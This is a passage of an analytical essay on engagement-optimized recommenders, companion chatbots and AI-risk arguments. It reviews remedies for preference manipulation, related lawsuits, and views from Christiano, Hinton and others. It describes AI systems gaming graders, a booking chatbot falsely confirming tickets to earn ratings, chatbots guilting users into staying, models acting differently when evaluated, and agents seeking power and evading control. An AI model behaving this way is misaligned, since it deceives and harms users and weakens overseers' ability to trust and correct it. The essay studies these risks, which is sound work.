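Shortening a system's horizon removes its incentive to change a person now for the sake of later rewards. For example, a feed with a horizon of one or two steps leaves Bob alone. The remedy assumes that influencing a person increases reward only beyond the horizon, and that no process outside the learner selects for long-run success. Population-based training violated the second assumption in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The angry post violates the first, because it changes the reader's mood before she decides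 whether to press "like".

A short-sighted feed, which optimizes only for the user's next choice, can also change people's tastes even though it isn't rewarded for doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards content they expect to see more of. A long-horizon feed drove most of them to the same narrow range of tastes, and a short-sighted feed pushed them the same way, though less strongly.

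### Leaving a path out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long horizon but stops the agent from counting some effects of its actions. The designers first label part of the world as delicate, meaning that they can't easily say what it should be like and that deliberately influencing it could do harm. A person's political beliefs might qualify. The agent then scores each action as if the delicate part would develop as it would have under a default action.

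Suppose the feed that chose between a calm post and an angry one treats the reader's mood as delicate and the calm post as the default. The angry post then scores 0.25, the chance that she would like it in a calm mood, and the calm post scores 0.30. The feed shows the calm post, although the angry one would have earned 0.40.

The agent can still respond to changes in the delicate part. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing in the short way, and the agent could barge them into the river. An ordinary agent barges them in. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because it scores the short way as if the person were still there. If the person ends up in the river anyway, it takes the short way.

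A feed built like this could adapt to a viewer whose friends had got her interested in politics. But if it accidentally radicalized someone, it would also keep serving her radicalized tastes, just as the ice-cream agent still takes the short way if it knocked the person in by accident.

The method needs a causal model of the user and a way to observe the user's delicate states. Over several steps, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the objective requires, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The delicate states must also be stable, meaning that side effects on them are unlikely to be bad.

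Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. The drift continued because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this could happen to real people if the content someone finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalize her, which they think it may be.

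The objective in the simulation protected readers' tastes but not their loyalty, on the view that a site may fairly win readers back by serving them well. Readers became more loyal after clicking, so the recommender still had an incentive to make them return. A habit of opening the app would also look like loyalty, so an objective that protects only tastes leaves in place the incentive to train users.

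Designers also cannot simply label a rater's beliefs as delicate. If the objective held her beliefs fixed, a truthful summary and a misleading one would score the same, and the system would learn nothing from her ratings.

### Penalties for changing people's preferences

Carroll and colleagues leave the path in place and try to make it less profitable. They fit a model to records of what a platform offered its users and what they chose, and use it to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone deploys it. They then compare the predicted tastes with two baselines that they consider fairly safe: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes she would develop if recommendations were random. At each step, the recommender maximizes the expected value of

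$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

where $\hat r_t(u)$ is how much somebody with tastes $u$ would value the item that the user chose. Her actual tastes are $u_t$, her initial tastes are $u_0$, her tastes under random recommendations are $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights.

Whether the system converts Bob depends on how much weight the designer gives his original standards. Over ten steps, converting him earned 800 points and leaving him alone earned 100. By his original standards, the conspiracy theories are worth −1,000 and being left alone is worth 100. If the designer adds those scores with a weight of 1, the totals are −200 for converting him and 200 for leaving him alone. With a weight below about 0.64, the system still converts him. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so a weight that protects him also stops her trainer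 from nudging her off the couch.

In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight. These are average totals over ten steps:

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
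| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty cut engagement (the value by current tastes) by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large. The rise in the sum is unsurprising because the penalized recommenders maximize it. It is more encouraging that a recommender trained entirely on the fitted user model reached 15.52 with the simulated users. However, the method assumes that designers know roughly how tastes lead to choices, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

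The baseline of random recommendations also leaves room for training, because it is an intermittent schedule, with a good clip appearing every so often. If such a schedule teaches people to keep swiping, the penalty treats that much training as natural. The penalty also measures only what people like, and leaves out how often they reach for their phones.

### Changing the rewards for checking

Remedies for training act on the links between a person's action, the reward it brings, and what she does next. Suppose a messaging app delivers messages as they arrive, and half of a woman's checks find a new one. Under the simple learning rule, she comes to expect a reward of about 0.5 from each check. If the app starts delivering messages only at noon and at six, checks at any other time bring nothing. With the earlier learning rate of 0.2, five empty checks bring her expectation below 0.2, the level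 at which she gives up. She may well take longer to stop, because people used to occasional rewards tend to persist.

Laboratory experiments provide the best measurements of how a reward schedule affects behavior. Posting slowed modestly in the meme experiment, and behavior shifted more in the choice tasks, where participants could not stop.

Friction makes an action take more effort without changing its reward. In Lindström and colleagues' model, the best wait between posts is $\sqrt{C/\bar R}$, so making a post four times as much effort doubles the wait. Habit delays this effect. In Turner and colleagues' model, if friction would lengthen a purely reward-driven person's wait from two days to four, somebody with a habit weight of 0.75 would at first wait only 2.5 days. Her wait then grows as the longer intervals become her new habit.

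Changing a default can have a similar effect. If autoplay is off, the next clip starts only when she chooses it. But the field experiment on X showed that removing a feature does not necessarily undo what people did while they had it.

### Breaks that bring people back

Many platforms let users schedule reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, designed an algorithm that schedules these reminders itself, with the aim of increasing long-term engagement. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The rate $\lambda$ at which someone turns to the platform feeds on her interest $z$, which recovers when she rests:

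$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\alpha\lambda + \beta z\lambda(1-p) \qquad\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma z(1-z) - \delta z\lambda(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of visits on which the platform suggests a break instead of showing an item. The other symbols are constants: $\alpha$ is how fast visiting dies away by itself, $\beta$ is how strongly good items draw her back, $\gamma$ is how fast her interest recovers and $\delta$ is how fast use depletes it. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the visiting rate at which she settles:

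$$\lambda^* = \frac{\gamma}{\delta(1-p)}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta(1-p)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is four times $\alpha$. Without breaks, $\lambda^*$ is $0.75\,\gamma/\delta$. If the platform suggests a break on half of a user's visits, $\lambda^*$ rises to $\gamma/\delta$. She sees a third fewer items but turns to the platform a third more often. That is an improvement if the concern is the time she loses to clips, but the breaks may have made a habit of reaching for the phone worse.

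Saig and Rosenfeld found that their algorithm clearly outperformed short-sighted alternatives on interactions simulated from two real datasets. This is evidence about engagement, but it doesn't show whether breaks weaken a habit. A regulator who requires breaks should therefore specify their purpose, because a company can tune them to keep people coming back.

### Letting considered preferences count

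A feed may also reward impulses because it cannot distinguish them from what people want on reflection. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to start on an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to continue. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but can't stop listening to a favourite singer.

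Say that she listens to the singer for ten minutes on average and to calm music for four. If she accepts whatever the service offers, it will offer the singer. For the service to favor calm music, she has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, so that the singer's average falls below four minutes. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this works only for users who look far enough ahead. The service steers everyone else towards its own objective.

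A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings the user no benefit, reduces how far ahead she needs to think. The click lets her show that she doesn't want more of something without refusing it. This friction gives the service better information, so it helps most when the company wants to serve users' considered preferences but cannot see them. The model behind this result assumes that her interests stay fixed during a session, so we can't infer from it whether the signal would weaken a habit.

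### Auditing reward schedules

George and colleagues propose using their fixed points, the levels at which a user's preference would settle, to detect training from its effects. An auditor would calculate them from a log of each user's choices and rewards, and flag the reward schedule if the fixed point for unrewarded choices lies outside the range found in people nobody is steering.

The auditor can work without the company's code but needs a comparison group of unsteered people, who may be hard to find among regular social media users. George and colleagues developed the method on tasks with two possible responses, and adapting it to scrolling would mean deciding what counts as an unrewarded swipe. An unusual result also would not show that anyone intended it.

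They suggest using the same measurements to identify susceptible people before any manipulation begins. This could help a regulator protect those people, but it could also help a company find people to manipulate.

### What courts and regulators have found

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury blamed the addictive design of the two services for damage to a young woman's health (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, July 2026).

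A larger case went to trial in Oakland in August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had violated their consumer protection laws (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The jury only advises the judge, who makes the final ruling. When the trial began, Bansal expected a verdict in October.

In their opening statements, the states argued that Meta's platforms preyed on the vulnerability of young brains (Associated Press, *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability*, 2026). They also allege that Meta misled the public about the risks to children (Revell, *Meta heads to trial over alleged social media addiction, risks to children*, 2026), and all 29 states accuse the company of illegally collecting children's data.

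The European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design in February 2026. The company could respond before any final decision.

The claims about addictive design, including the Commission's, concern the user as a trained learner. A jury can find that an app's design is addictive without deciding whether an algorithm learned to change the user to increase its own reward. The claim that Meta misled the public is about a company deceiving the public, not a product deceiving the people who rate it. The claim about children's data is more closely related to what a feed learns from, but a feed with less data about children could still increase its reward by influencing them.

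### Fixing one process and leaving the other

A video app's engineers might adopt a path-specific objective and label both tastes and habits as delicate, so that the feed is no longer rewarded for making users keener or more dependent. But if the designers also included a daily prize draw that opens at a random time and pays out on about a third of visits, with odds copied from a casino game and never adjusted, people could still learn to check the app all day. Retraining the feed in a world where it could not change users would produce the same feed, so a test for user tampering would not detect a problem. To prevent the constant checking, the designers would have to change or drop the draw.

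Suppose the booking chatbot has no features that might form a habit. It sends no notifications, offers no streaks or prizes, and closes after each booking, and most customers use it once. The company still trains it on their ratings. When the booking tool fails, telling the customer that she has a ticket still earns a better rating than admitting the error. An audit of reward schedules would find no drift in her behaviour, because she has visited only once. The company could stop the lie by basing the chatbot's reward on whether the airline has issued a ticket.

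The companion chatbot probably needs both remedies. If the company only stops rewarding it for long sessions, a daily login bonus can still bring people back out of habit. Removing only the bonus would leave the chatbot rewarded for making people feel guilty about leaving, since that can prolong sessions.

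## What each argument about AI risk needs to assume

Engagement-optimized products come up in at least six arguments about AI risk. Based on how the two processes work, the arguments about precedent and supervision seem to require a product that influenced the source of its reward, and the argument about companions seems to require people who learn from reward. The argument about wireheading would require facts about human learners but no product. The argument about changing preferences would work with either process, and the argument about poor proxies would require neither. Most of these guesses are correct, though several of the arguments work with weaker assumptions.

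| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Feeds have learned to influence the people whose clicks reward them. More capable systems will be better at this. | More capable systems will tamper with their rewards more. |
| Supervision | Companies train AI on people's judgements. A capable system can influence those judgements. | Human feedback cannot keep strong AI under control. |
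| Companions | Chatbots can offer rewarding company at any hour. People return to what rewards them and grow attached to it. | AI companions will capture people's time and affection. |
| Changing preferences | An aligned AI does what people want. AI changes what people want. | AI can corrupt the target of alignment. |
| Wireheading | Brains learn from reward, and animals and people stimulate their reward systems directly if they can. AI systems also learn from reward. | AI systems will wirehead when they can. |
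| Proxy | Products maximize engagement. Engagement is a poor measure of value to the user. | Maximizing engagement does harm. |

### Feeds as a precedent

In *Human Compatible*, Russell briefly makes the precedent argument by describing how click-maximizing algorithms change people and then asking readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. Everitt and colleagues are more careful, since they say that whether a feed is tampering depends on its intended task.

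If a feed's owners wanted only clicks, and the feed changed people so that they clicked more, it would be a precedent for an AI system that does exactly what its owners asked by manipulating people. That problem is different from reward tampering and could be just as alarming, but a safeguard against reward tampering would not prevent it.

The argument also requires that the feed learned its behaviour because influencing people raised its reward. A slot machine with fixed odds wouldn't support the argument, because it has learned nothing and so provides no evidence about what a better learner would do.

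Even a feed that does learn may be a poor guide to more capable systems. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that making recommenders serve their users better would also help researchers align far more capable AI. Vendrov wrote in the comments that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share, can carry out complex new sequences of actions to pursue an objective. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked how Vendrov knew this, and said that in most of the cases he was aware of, such systems seemed better described as repeating what had worked well in the past.

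If Shah is right, a feed can learn to rely on a way of influencing people only after trying it by chance. A system that plans could use a method it had never tried, which would give people much less warning. We would then learn little from feeds about systems that plan, which are the more dangerous case.

A system can get better at influencing people without planning. Kasirzadeh and Evans's fairly simple learner found its polarizing strategy by trial and error. A more capable learner can search through far more strategies, which for a chatbot include anything it can write.

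The first premise is the weaker one. For now, the precedent is better established in simulations than in anybody's actual feed.

### High scores and human supervision

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, explained their concern by saying that training gives AI systems an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching them to help people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

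Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He had estimated the risk over the same period at 15%, all things considered, in his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because the coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down.

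Christiano is concerned that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could motivate the agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. His argument assumes a gap between scoring well and doing what people intended, and a system that comes to pursue something close to the score. It doesn't require the system to tamper with the source of its reward. His statement doesn't mention influencing the people who rate the AI, and the reward might come from a program that runs tests on code.

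Hinton's version is about what people are able to judge. He asked how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a much more intelligent system, and compared it to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult. A rater can fail at supervision even if no one influences her. If an annotator has always preferred long answers, a chatbot that learns to write them exploits a flaw she already had without changing her, which is reward gaming.

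The supervision argument in the table does need to assume a tampered source, because it depends on the system's ability to influence judgements. The false booking confirmation is a small example. Checking with the airline would stop that lie, but would do nothing about an annotator's taste for long answers or an agent that seeks power because power helps it score well.

Christiano also said in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Højmark and colleagues measured something similar in versions of o3. This adjustment also leaves the evaluator unchanged, but it makes her observations a worse guide to how the system will behave when she isn't watching.

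Suppose instead that an annotator learns from reward. The chatbot's answers are funny, so she comes to enjoy her job and rates twice as many a day. The chatbot has trained her, but her ratings may be as accurate as before, so her training alone doesn't imply that supervision has gotten worse. It becomes a problem only if her enjoyment starts to affect her ratings, in which case she is also a tampered source of reward.

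Someone could reply that human feedback seems to have worked rather well so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Companies can also build better graders, for instance by giving raters tools or checking their verdicts against facts.

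Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary of his interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

That reply supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the table. It gives reason to expect human feedback to become less reliable as raters become less able to check what they rate, but it doesn't show that human feedback can't work. How quickly reliability falls probably depends on the task. People soon discover a false booking, but a flawed plan for a ten-year research programme may look fine to everybody until it is too late to change its grade.

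### Companions that people return to

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots, had earlier made the case for worrying about AI companions in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites figures from 2023 and 2024 for Character.AI, which hosts AI companions. The platform received 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth as many as Google Search, and people spent on average four times as long with its characters as with ChatGPT. The paper also quotes a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot, talked to it for hours without a break and felt "emotionally hijacked".

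Their explanation starts from the brain's reward system, which responds to being liked or understood much as it does to material rewards. A chatbot can supply such rewards whenever somebody opens the app. This is the trained-learner reading, and the claim about people's time seems to need something like it, because it concludes that they will keep coming back.

The chatbot needn't learn anything. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after exchanging only a few messages with it, she asked him to leave the room.

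Affection may not need reward learning either. Kirk and colleagues list features that make an interaction feel like a relationship, including continuity and the sense that the other party would be hard to replace. A user might stay with a chatbot because she has already told it the whole history of her divorce and doesn't want to explain it again. People stay with a family doctor for similar reasons, without needing to be conditioned. So the trained-learner reading fits the claim about time better than the claim about affection.

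A tampered source of reward isn't enough for the argument. If a chatbot's guilt-inducing farewell keeps every new user talking for ten extra minutes, but none of them ever returns, its recorded session length and reward both rise without it capturing anyone.

A defender of AI companions can object that the word "capture" makes a benefit sound like a harm. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that users describe relief from loneliness, and that the support may have helped to prevent suicide for some of them. If a woman without friends gains something that feels like a friend, it seems odd to say that it has captured her time, when we wouldn't say that about a choir she sings in every week.

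The reply is that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI, so the people who rely most on AI companions may be those with the fewest human relationships to lose. A companion that never disagrees may also make them less able to tolerate people who do. This is plausible, but the month-long trial found no discernible effect of warmth on loneliness. The argument supports a prediction about how much time users spend with the product. The conclusion that this time harms them needs a further premise about what they lose by spending it.

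### When is it "social reward hacking"?

Kirk and colleagues' term "social reward hacking" covers both a gain for the product and a loss for the user. An AI does this if it uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in a way that puts short-term rewards in the AI's objective ahead of the user's long-term wellbeing. The short-term rewards might be longer conversations, better ratings or more personal information. The definition applies whether the cues work by rewarding the user, making them feel guilty or giving them a false belief.

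The system's gain and the user's loss don't always occur together. A language tutor might discover that praise makes lessons longer, while its pupils learn more Spanish and are glad of it. A company might write "I missed you" into a chatbot's greeting but train the chatbot only on factual accuracy. If a lonely user then neglects her friends, she is worse off, though the chatbot's reward hasn't changed. Neither case fits the definition, and the second shows that the definition misses some of the harm companion chatbots do.

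A chatbot's reward can rise while its user is harmed, even if the two have little to do with each other. For example, a chatbot might tell jokes that make conversations longer and also give bad dieting advice. Its reward goes up and its user's health gets worse, but the company could correct the advice without shortening any conversations. In contrast, when a chatbot makes a user feel guilty for leaving to go to bed, the extra minutes that raise its reward are minutes of lost sleep, so the company can't prevent the harm without giving up the reward.

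Using one term for both the product's gain and the user's loss is justified when the same change in the user produces both. To test this, one can remove the part that harms the user and see whether the reward falls. If it does, further training on that reward will tend to make the harm worse. If it doesn't, the harm may be a mistake that further training won't affect. People who warn that engagement training makes chatbots steadily more harmful therefore need cases like the farewell, where removing the harm would lower the reward.

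Reward hacking ordinarily conflicts with what an AI's operators want, but the definition from Kirk and colleagues replaces the operators' objectives with the user's wellbeing. The two definitions match if the company wants to help its users. If the company only wants people to spend more time on its product, a chatbot that keeps them awake is doing what the company wants, so it isn't reward hacking in the ordinary sense. Kirk and colleagues note that companies might engineer such behaviour on purpose, for profit or for political reasons. "Exploitation" would describe that more accurately than "hacking", and it would place the blame on the company instead of on a fault in training.

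They also give flattery as an example, but flattery fits the definition only if it changes what somebody wants or how she sees herself.

### A target that moves

Relationships with AI also complicate the idea of alignment. Kirk and colleagues divide conventional alignment into two steps, specifying what people want and checking whether the AI provides it. A chatbot that somebody confides in for years can affect both steps, because it can change her preferences and how she perceives what it does. They conclude that alignment becomes a "non-stationary target".

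Either process could change what people want. A chatbot does this if it earns better ratings by making people fond of flattery, and a feed does it if its rewards give a viewer a taste for slow clips. But each process can also run without changing anyone's preferences. A woman who believes a false booking confirmation still wants to go to New York. Someone who opens an app out of habit may still wish she read more novels, in which case a system designed to satisfy her considered preferences would have the same target as before.

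Preferences can also change without either process, as when people grow fond of clips that a feed picked at random. The argument therefore needs to assume only that AI changes preferences, however it does so. How it changes them affects how bad the result is likely to be, because a random feed will push tastes in no particular direction, while a system that gains from the change will push them in whatever direction raises its reward.

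The difficulty is that preferences change all the time. People go to university, move abroad or have children, and then want different things. Few would say that these experiences corrupted their preferences. If there never was a fixed set of preferences, it is unclear what AI could corrupt. And if earlier preferences always took priority, Diana's old preference for the couch would have to override her later enthusiasm for running.

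This objection shows that a change in people's tastes isn't enough to establish tampering, but it also matters whether the change was caused by the system those tastes are used to judge. Suppose we judge a video service by whether people like what it shows them. If it is bad at finding good documentaries, it could improve its results by finding better ones or by getting people to prefer game shows, which are easier to find. People's approval is then no longer an independent measure of the service. A university also changes its students' tastes, and we would be suspicious of one that measured its success only by asking graduates whether they approved of how it had changed them.

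The reply still doesn't settle which changes are acceptable. Kirk and colleagues concede that legitimate changes are hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice, and Carroll and colleagues' model gives Bob and Diana identical numbers. The argument establishes that alignment needs some standard besides what people want at the moment, but it doesn't supply one.

### The pill that most people refuse

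The wireheading argument does not depend on the existence of feeds or chatbots. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes animals that stimulate their own reward systems, and asks whether programs that learn by reinforcement, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo, could do something similar. The argument uses evidence about brains to draw a conclusion about what artificial learners will do.

Even if someone showed that a product meets the conditions for induced wireheading, that would be weaker evidence about AI risk than it sounds. It would show that an outside party can capture a reward learner, but the worry about AI is that the learner will find a shortcut to reward by itself. Olds and Milner's rats didn't set up their own shortcut either, so people who seek out drugs are a better comparison.

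Many people don't seek out ways to trigger reward directly. A mathematician offered a pill that would give her the feeling of having proved a great theorem, without the proof, would probably refuse it. If people learn from reward and still turn down the largest reward available, the inference from "learns from reward" to "will wirehead" looks doubtful.

The simple learning rule explains how she can refuse. Suppose she expects a reward of 1 from an evening of mathematics and 0 from the pill, which she has never tried. The pill would in fact give her 10. She chooses by what she has learned to expect, so she chooses mathematics, and since she never takes the pill, its value stays at 0. If she takes it once, with a learning rate of 0.2, its value becomes

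$$0 + 0.2\,(10 - 0) = 2$$

Once she has taken the pill, she will keep choosing it because it offers more reward than mathematics does. Reward learning predicts wireheading after the first dose but not before it. This is close to Turner's point that training a system with reward need not make reward its goal.

Whether an AI system would also refuse depends on how it chooses its actions. Many learning algorithms occasionally try random actions to learn their effects. If one takes the equivalent of the pill at random once in every 1,000 decisions, its chance of avoiding it for 10,000 decisions is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A system that plans by predicting its future reward signal doesn't need to try the pill first, because it can predict that taking it will bring a reward of 10 instead of 1. A system that scores its plans by its current reward function, as in one of Everitt and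 colleagues' designs, will refuse as the mathematician does.

People also have protections that an artificial learner might lack. They have heard warnings, seen what addiction does to others, and probably evolved some useful aversions. When people refuse addictive drugs, it may be more because of these protections than because of anything general about reward learning. Some people also don't refuse. Human learners therefore show that a reward learner can wirehead but doesn't have to. To predict that a particular AI system will wirehead, one has to know how it explores and what it uses to score its plans.

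### Poor proxies and human weaknesses

Vendrov and Nixon make the proxy argument about the largest recommenders, whose metrics they describe as easy to measure but "only weakly correlated with what users care about". People were spending about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. By their rough estimate, if that time is 1% worse than it could be, the loss is equivalent to a million years of healthy life a year. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov says he has very low confidence that the numbers mean anything.

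This argument doesn't need to assume that the product changes anyone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives a real example in which people clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximized those clicks would make the site worse without changing its users' tastes or giving them a habit.

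Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a recommender whose users stay exactly as they are. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Every video has five features that people may value, such as its genre and story, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Let $\Delta_R$ be the distance between what the video offers and what the user prefers, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between its tricks and the ones she is susceptible to. She watches to the end with probability

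$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

The value of watching, compared with whatever else she would have done, is $10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$. The tricks don't appear in this formula because they don't benefit her.

In an invented example, a recommender can show a user one of two videos. The first suits her tastes well ($\Delta_R^2$ = 0.05), but its tricks mostly don't work on her ($\Delta_p^2$ = 0.70). She will finish it 47% of the time, and watching it is worth 5 to her. The second suits her less well ($\Delta_R^2$ = 0.13), but its tricks work on her ($\Delta_p^2$ = 0.12). She will finish it 78% of the time, and watching it is worth −3 to her. If the recommender earns a point for every finished video, it will show her the second.

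Across 150 simulated users, a recommender that had complete information about them got an average of about 77% of its videos watched to the end and left users about 2.4 points a day worse off. One that chose the video they would most prefer got only 46% watched to the end, but left them about 3 points better off.

Gorman and Armstrong's main claim is that an AI is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. An AI that knows only a person's values has to offer her something she wants to achieve its goal, while one that knows only her irrationalities can only exploit them. In their simulation, the recommender that started with knowledge of users' preferences harmed them least among those maximizing finished videos. The one that started with knowledge of their irrationalities initially exploited these as much as it could.

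There is a practical difficulty behind this. Behaviour doesn't reveal which is which. Somebody who finishes a series at three in the morning may love it, or may not care for it much and be unable to resist a cliffhanger. In Gorman and Armstrong's notation, preferences $R$ and the way a person acts on them $p$ together contain more information than her behaviour $\pi$ does:

$$H(R, p) > H(\pi)$$

where $H$ measures information. To separate the two, designers have to add assumptions about what counts as a preference. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend that an AI learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases and then working out their values from what they do.

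The claim is reasonable for a recommender, but it doesn't hold in general. The simulation assumes that satisfying a preference benefits the user and that exploiting a weakness doesn't, and this assumption largely determines the ranking. Knowledge of someone's values can also be used to harm them. A blackmailer, for example, needs to know what his victim cares about most. The advantage of starting with knowledge of preferences also faded in the simulation, because every recommender that maximized finished videos gradually learned the rest and ended up behaving like the one given full information. The important difference between that recommender and the one that chose what users would prefer was the objective.

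Knowledge of people's weaknesses matters more for the companion argument, if the way people learn from reward counts as a weakness. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered choices far better after training on an accurate model of the learner.

The harder question for the proxy argument is whether a poor proxy does harm, or only less good than a better one would. Shah pressed this point in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, which blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Two of the four sources for these claims were news articles, which he gave no weight. The third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was about phones, whose effects might come from email as easily as from recommenders. A note added to the essay in October 2021 conceded that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite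 weak and speculative".

In Gorman and Armstrong's formula, whether maximizing engagement harms the user depends on what she would otherwise be doing. Suppose she is stuck on a train, so the alternative to watching is worth 10 points less, and each finished video is worth 10 points more to her by comparison. The recommender that maximizes finished videos would leave her about 5.3 points a day better off (−2.4 plus 77% of 10), and the one that follows her preferences about 7.6. Maximizing engagement would no longer harm her, even though engagement is as poor a proxy as before.

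Vendrov replied that he thought some changes, such as optimizing for what people would say about their choices on later reflection, would likely be hugely positive even if recommenders had caused no particular problem. Shah answered that without a clear problem to fix, it is very uncertain whether any given change will help or hurt. The later work on YouTube Shorts gives Vendrov some support, since correcting the measure of engagement raised viewers' enjoyment a little. But an improvement that small is what one would expect if the original measure was somewhat inaccurate, and it doesn't show that the earlier feed was harming viewers.
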